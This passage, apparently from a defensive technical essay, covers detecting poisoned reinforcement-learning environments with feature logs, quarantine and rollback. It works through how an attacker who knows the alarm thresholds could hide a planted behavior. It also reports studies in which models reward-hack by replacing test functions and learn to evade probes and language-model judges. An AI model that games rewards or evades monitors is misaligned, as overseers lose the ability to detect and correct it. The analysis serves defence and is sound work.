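| Files and history | Nothing unusual | A mistake | A mistake, or a change that serves someone's interest |

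Accidental bias and poison give nearly the same results on the middle three tests. Passing all three is therefore strong evidence of where the drift came from, but almost no help in deciding between these two explanations. The files and history are the only evidence with much chance of telling them apart.

Even strong evidence from the files may not be enough, because poisons are probably rare. Nobody has published a reliable count, so suppose that one alarm in 1,000 comes from a poison. Suppose also that a discovery like the contractor's link to the library is 20 times as likely under poisoning as otherwise. The probability of a poison is then

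$$P = \frac{0.001 \times 20}{0.001 \times 20 + 0.999 \times 1} \approx 2\%$$

Of 100,000 alarms, for example, 100 would come from poisons. If the developer made such a discovery in 60% of those 100 cases and 3% of the others, 3,057 cases would look suspicious, and only 60 of them would be real poisons.

A second piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability to 29%, and a third to 89%, but only if each piece is independent of the others. The contractor's role at the library and the script that used it are closely related, so counting both at full strength would overstate the probability.

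### Quarantine and rollback

A 2% chance of poisoning is far too low for an accusation, but it can be high enough to justify removing an environment. Let $h$ be the expected harm from the drift whatever its origin, $m$ the additional harm if someone planted it, and $c$ the cost of acting. Acting makes sense if

$$h + P\,m > c$$

Suppose that removing shop reports and repeating 40 steps costs $20,000, the drift itself would cause $5,000 of harm ($h$), and a planted preference would cause another $1 million. With $P$ at 2%, the expected harm is $25,000, which exceeds the $20,000 cost, so the developer should act. If the library sent users' data to an unknown server, $h$ alone could justify acting, and the contractor's motives would hardly matter. If the drift were an extra bullet point, the developer could note it and continue.

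Intent matters more in deciding what to do next. A mistake needs to be repaired, but if the cause is a poison, the developer should also search the supplier's other environments for behaviors that haven't triggered an alarm. It is worth starting that search with the contractor's work, even at 2%.

To quarantine an environment, the developer stops training on it but keeps its files and rollouts as evidence. Quarantine is easy to reverse, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the control runs. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company similarly paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models after a series of security incidents, and briefly paused internal ones, while it put new safeguards in place. In a later post on cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage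 misaligned behavior.

Quarantining the biased test stops the rare library's share from growing but doesn't reverse the growth. Once the test is gone, the reward no longer favors either library, so the share would probably stay near 0.3%. Returning to the checkpoint at step 360 removes the drift but discards 40 steps of training, and the longer the developer waits for certainty, the more steps a rollback discards.

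The developer can repair the environment without deciding whether the bias was deliberate. Shop reports needs only a test that compares dates as dates, or a sentence in the task description that specifies the date format. Zhang and colleagues repaired task descriptions in SWE-Gym, and on one task an added sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed their checks, and they removed the tasks they couldn't repair. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the same number of original tasks. Fixing or removing biased tasks can therefore be worth the effort even if nobody tampered with them.

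The developer also has to find out where the rollouts went. If rollouts from shop reports have already entered another model's training data, as the goblins did with GPT-5.5, returning to step 360 won't remove them.

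## What can an attacker who knows the thresholds still do?

An attacker who knows the logged features, baselines and alarm levels can keep a planted behavior from triggering an alarm, but usually only by making it rarer, slower to spread or limited to fewer prompts. Developers should plan for such an attacker. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) cites Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a security measure must not depend on keeping its workings secret.

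No published experiment seems to test a poison designed to stay below the thresholds of a feature log. Lai and colleagues didn't design their planted server calls to evade a count, and they leave open whether a purpose-built detector would catch the calls. The evidence therefore comes from statistics, from research on hidden radio signals and poisoned intrusion detectors, and from experiments in which a model trains against a monitor.

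### Small shifts

Suppose that 1% of a model's programs contain a certain coding idiom, and that an alarm goes off when the count is three standard deviations above its expected value. In $n$ independent programs with a base rate of $p$, the expected count reaches the alarm level after an increase of

$$3\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

An attacker who knows the thresholds can hide about 30 extra programs in a sample of 10,000 and about 300 in a sample of 1,000,000. The number grows with the square root of the sample size, so the hidden rate falls from 0.3% to 0.03%.

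An attacker who added that many would still set off the alarm in about half of all checks, because chance raises the count as often as it lowers it. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) calculates how much a radio sender can transmit to a receiver without being detected by a "warden" who uses the best possible test. Over $n$ uses of the channel, the sender can hide a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. If the number grows any faster, either the warden detects the transmission or the receiver can't reliably decode it.

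Part of their proof also applies to counts. If $\alpha$ is the probability of a false alarm and $\beta$ the probability of a missed detection, a test that ignores the data has $\alpha + \beta = 1$. For a small shift $\delta$ in the feature's rate, even the best test has

$$\alpha + \beta \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\delta}{2}\sqrt{\frac{n}{p(1-p)}}$$

To keep this sum at 0.9 or more, the attacker can safely add about 20 programs in a million. The risk grows as the rate rises from 20 to 300 in a million.

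The developer's best defense is to sum the counts over the whole run. If each of 100 checkpoints generates 10,000 programs, 30 extra programs at every checkpoint add up to 3,000, which is ten times the alarm level for a million programs.

The attacker also needs innocent outputs to hide among, so much less can hide if the feature is normally rare:

| Base rate | Extra programs that can hide in a million |
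|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.01% | 30 |
| 0 | About 3 |

The last row follows from the rule of three. This favors the developer, because many of the most harmful features, such as a connection to an unknown server, have a base rate near zero.

### Uncertain baselines

The square-root law assumes that the warden knows the background noise level. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) reviews the case where the warden is unsure of it. If the warden uses a simple power threshold, the sender can then transmit at a constant rate without detection, however long the warden listens. The square-root limit returns if the warden can measure the noise during quiet periods. The paper then shows that a jammer who keeps changing power at random makes a constant hidden rate possible again, whatever detector the warden uses, because earlier quiet periods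 no longer reveal the current noise.

A frozen reference works like a quiet period, but ordinary learning then moves the feature, much as the jammer changes the noise. Suppose that the idiom's rate in clean runs has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points around 1%. The alarm level then has to allow for both kinds of variation:

| Programs counted | Extra programs that can hide, exact baseline | Extra programs that can hide, varying baseline |
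|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 42 |
| 1 million | 300 | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 3,000 | 300,000 |

With the varying baseline, the hidden rate never falls below 0.3 percentage points, so more rollouts eventually stop helping.

This cover is less reliable than it looks. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) points out that earlier work assumed the noise was always at the worst level for the warden. Under that assumption, if the noise can be anywhere from half to twice its nominal level, the sender can hide a signal 1.5 times as strong as the nominal noise. The paper instead averages over the possible noise levels. If the warden's two error rates must still add up to at least 90%, its formula allows a signal only 0.07 times as strong as the nominal noise.

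Neither an attacker nor the developer can know in advance how far ordinary learning will move a feature in a particular run, but the developer can reduce the variation with paired control runs.

### Slow shifts

A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can miss slow changes, because the baseline moves with them. Suppose the idiom's rate rises by 0.01 percentage points per checkpoint, doubling from 1% to 2% after 100 checkpoints. With 10,000 programs per checkpoint, the expected difference between consecutive checkpoints is one program, while random variation typically changes that difference by about 14.

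A frozen reference doesn't move with the rise. If the developer knows the reference rate exactly, the expected count at a single checkpoint reaches the three-standard-deviation level after 30 checkpoints. The cumulative total reaches its own level after 15 checkpoints.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this problem in network intrusion detectors that learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. An attacker can manipulate the traffic a detector learns from so that it misses later attacks. The researchers tested several of these poisoning techniques against one detector and developed a defense.

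Kloft and Laskov calculated how much poisoned data an attacker needs to shift a simple detector that flags any point too far from the average of past data. The attacker sends points just inside the alarm distance, and each one pulls the average slightly toward the attacker's goal. If the average includes all past points, each new point has less influence than the last, so the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance the average has to move. If it includes only a fixed number of points, the number needed grows in proportion to that distance.

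For example, suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points and the attacker wants to move the average by five times the alarm distance. This takes about 5,000 points with the fixed memory and about 147,000 with unlimited memory. New points cannot move a frozen reference.

These figures assume that the attacker controls all new data. Kloft and Laskov also prove that limiting the attacker's share of the data can put a strict upper bound on how far the average moves. A developer who needs a moving baseline could cap each supplier's share of the rollouts in that baseline.

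With a frozen reference, harmless changes also accumulate and keep setting off alarms. A reasonable compromise is to add a newer baseline for a feature only after someone has read examples and explained the change, and to keep the original chart running beside it. Neither baseline can reveal a behavior that already occurred at the same rate when the developer recorded the reference.

### Confined shifts

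If a planted idiom appears in 70% of answers to a kind of request that makes up 0.5% of prompts, its overall rate rises by only about 0.35 percentage points. In 10,000 programs, that is 35 extra examples, barely above the idiom's alarm level of 30. Of the 50 programs written for that kind of request, about 35 would contain the idiom, compared with fewer than one at the baseline rate.

Even tiny slices can be informative. If the request makes up 0.05% of prompts, the overall count rises by only three or four programs. The slice has five programs, but at the old rate, the chance that at least three of them would contain the idiom is about 1 in 100,000.

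Checking many slices weakens detection only slightly if the developer can list them. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014), in *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*, studied a warden who doesn't know which of $T$ time slots the sender will use. The warden has to watch every slot and raise the alarm threshold to avoid false alarms, but this increases the amount the sender can hide only by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log T}$. Going from a thousand slots to a million therefore increases that amount by about 41%.

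Nobody can list every kind of request. Just 40 yes-or-no properties of a prompt combine into about a trillion slices, and the attacker may choose a property that isn't among the 40.

Software can also work backward from the outputs to the prompts. In the example with 0.5% of prompts, about 135 of the 10,000 programs contain the idiom, and 35 of those (26%) come from the same unusual kind of request. A search for words, languages or topics that are overrepresented among the 135 prompts could find this kind of request without anyone defining the slice in advance. The search works only for properties that the software can detect.

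Reinforcement learning also limits which triggers an attacker can use. Lai and colleagues note that a trigger has to appear often enough in the training tasks for the reward to reinforce the behavior. A developer can therefore list the phrases that recur in those tasks and count features separately for each. Some triggers were also imprecise. When the triggers were medical phrases, the server calls also appeared on 28–29% of prompts without those phrases. However, the researchers didn't optimize their triggers, and they expect a more determined attacker could find more precise ones.

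A behavior learned in an earlier training stage may depend on a trigger that never occurs in the reinforcement learning tasks. Richter and colleagues warn that general prompts may never activate a backdoor, and in that case the rollouts would contain no instances of the behavior to count. To find it, the developer would need to try other prompts or inspect the earlier training data.

### Undisclosed features

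An attacker can also choose a feature that nobody logs. Keeping the feature list secret makes this harder, but the secret is difficult to keep because each time a developer rejects an environment, the supplier learns something about what the developer counts. Kloft and Laskov mention that attackers can use machine learning to reverse-engineer a detector.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from improving the list. Outside researchers can't point out a missing feature, a supplier can't check whether an accusation rests on a faulty extractor, and users can't tell whether the list is thorough.

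Cryptographers publish their methods and keep only a key secret, which they can replace if it leaks. A developer could similarly publish the extractors, the statistical tests and the rule for setting thresholds, but keep secret which features and panel prompts are in use that month. Before training, the developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret list combined with a random number. This short fingerprint doesn't reveal the list, but lets outsiders confirm later that the developer hasn't changed it.

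Rotation is useful for features that take a lot of compute to extract. Suppose a developer has 200 rules for coding idioms and runs a random 40 of them at each checkpoint. Each rule has a 20% chance of running at any given checkpoint and an 89% chance of running at least once in ten checkpoints. Imports and word counts don't need rotation, because they take little enough compute to measure every time.

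Stored rollouts are probably the best protection, because they let the developer check more features chosen after training, and an attacker can't steal the list of those features during training. Outside auditors could also add their own features if the developer gave them access to the rollouts.

### What staying hidden costs the attacker

A planted behavior has to stay rare to remain hidden, but its rate rises if it increases reward and falls if it reduces reward. A behavior at 0.03% would reach 1% after about 52 steps at the growth rate in one of Lai and colleagues' runs. An attacker who doesn't control the run would find it hard to keep the rate steady at 0.03%.

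*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies reward tampering in linear Markov decision processes, a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning. The attacker wants the learner to adopt a chosen behavior and is penalized for every change to a reward. The researchers give a test for whether the attacker can make that behavior look best without changing the rewards for the behavior itself.

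If the attacker has to alter rewards only when the learner does something other than what the attacker wants, the total alteration grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. Otherwise, it grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and a developer who independently recalculates a sample of rewards would keep finding altered ones.

Even the attack that requires fewer resources would be easy to see in a feature log that includes the attacker's chosen behavior, because an attack counts as successful in this theory only if the learner follows that behavior in nearly every episode. The theory doesn't cover language models or an attacker who would be satisfied with a very low rate.

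Whether a low rate is enough for the attacker depends on how much harm each example can do. An extra adjective in one of every 10,000 outputs would harm nobody. But if a model writes a million programs a day and one in 10,000 installs a malicious package, it produces 100 dangerous programs a day, and one could be enough if it runs inside a company the attacker is targeting.

For features like the malicious package, a developer shouldn't rely on a statistical threshold. A sandbox can block every package and outside address that isn't on an approved list, and a person can review requests for new ones. An attacker then has no permitted rate to stay under, although this approach takes more work in environments where agents need many packages.

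### Training against a logged feature

Even if there is no attacker, a developer who sees an unwanted feature rising and penalizes it in the reward can make it unreliable as a warning sign. The model may stop the behavior, or it may learn a version that the monitor doesn't recognize, and the measured rate falls in both cases.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested monitor-based penalties on Qwen3-4B, using either a probe of the model's internal activity or a language-model judge as the monitor. In the main environment, the model could pass a coding task without solving it by replacing the function that ran the tests. Most runs with a simple penalty still ended in reward hacking.

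With the probe, the model first learned to write hacks that the probe already misclassified. Later, its internal activity also changed in ways that lowered the probe's scores. With the judge, hacks more often came with reassuring text, and 29% had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in runs without a monitor. The evasion also worked on judges not used in training. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used for the penalty and by 30% to 34% for three other judges.

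The most worrying result for monitoring came from a run in which no reward hacking appeared. The probe was set to be very sensitive and at first wrongly flagged about 60% of responses. By step 400, the penalty had brought this close to zero. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on stored examples of reward hacking from other runs. It had detected 89% of them before training but only 48% afterward. A developer looking at the outputs would not have noticed this decline. This was a single run, although the researchers also saw the internal changes without reward hacking in runs with a different probe.

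How the developer applies the penalty may matter. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares penalties in the reward with penalties added directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. After 720 steps with direct loss penalties, none of the four monitors raised any alarms on a fixed set of responses that included known hacks, in any of the three random seeds. With reward penalties, the monitors still flagged nearly all the hacks and raised few false alarms.

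A likely reason is that with a loss penalty, the training algorithm can compute exactly how to change the internal activity to satisfy the monitor, while a reward penalty only indicates which outputs scored worse. But the fall from 89% to 48% happened with a reward penalty, so reward penalties aren't always safe. The many false alarms in that run may have added to the pressure on the probe.

A parser that counts imports doesn't depend on the model's internal activity, so changes in that activity can't make its counts wrong. But if training penalizes one form of an import or insecure idiom, it favors any equivalent form that the parser misses. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with ordinary feature counts.

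In Wong and colleagues' probe experiments, leaving flagged rollouts out of the update instead of penalizing them prevented the internal changes, but it didn't reliably prevent reward hacking. Even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in hacking, because rollouts that replaced the tests but also solved the task remained in the training data.

Repairing the environment is usually better than penalizing the feature. If a penalty is necessary, the developer should keep a different kind of measurement out of the reward, for example by penalizing what the parser finds and using the sandbox's records only for monitoring. A second language-model judge would be a poor choice for monitoring, since evasion of one judge carried over to the others.
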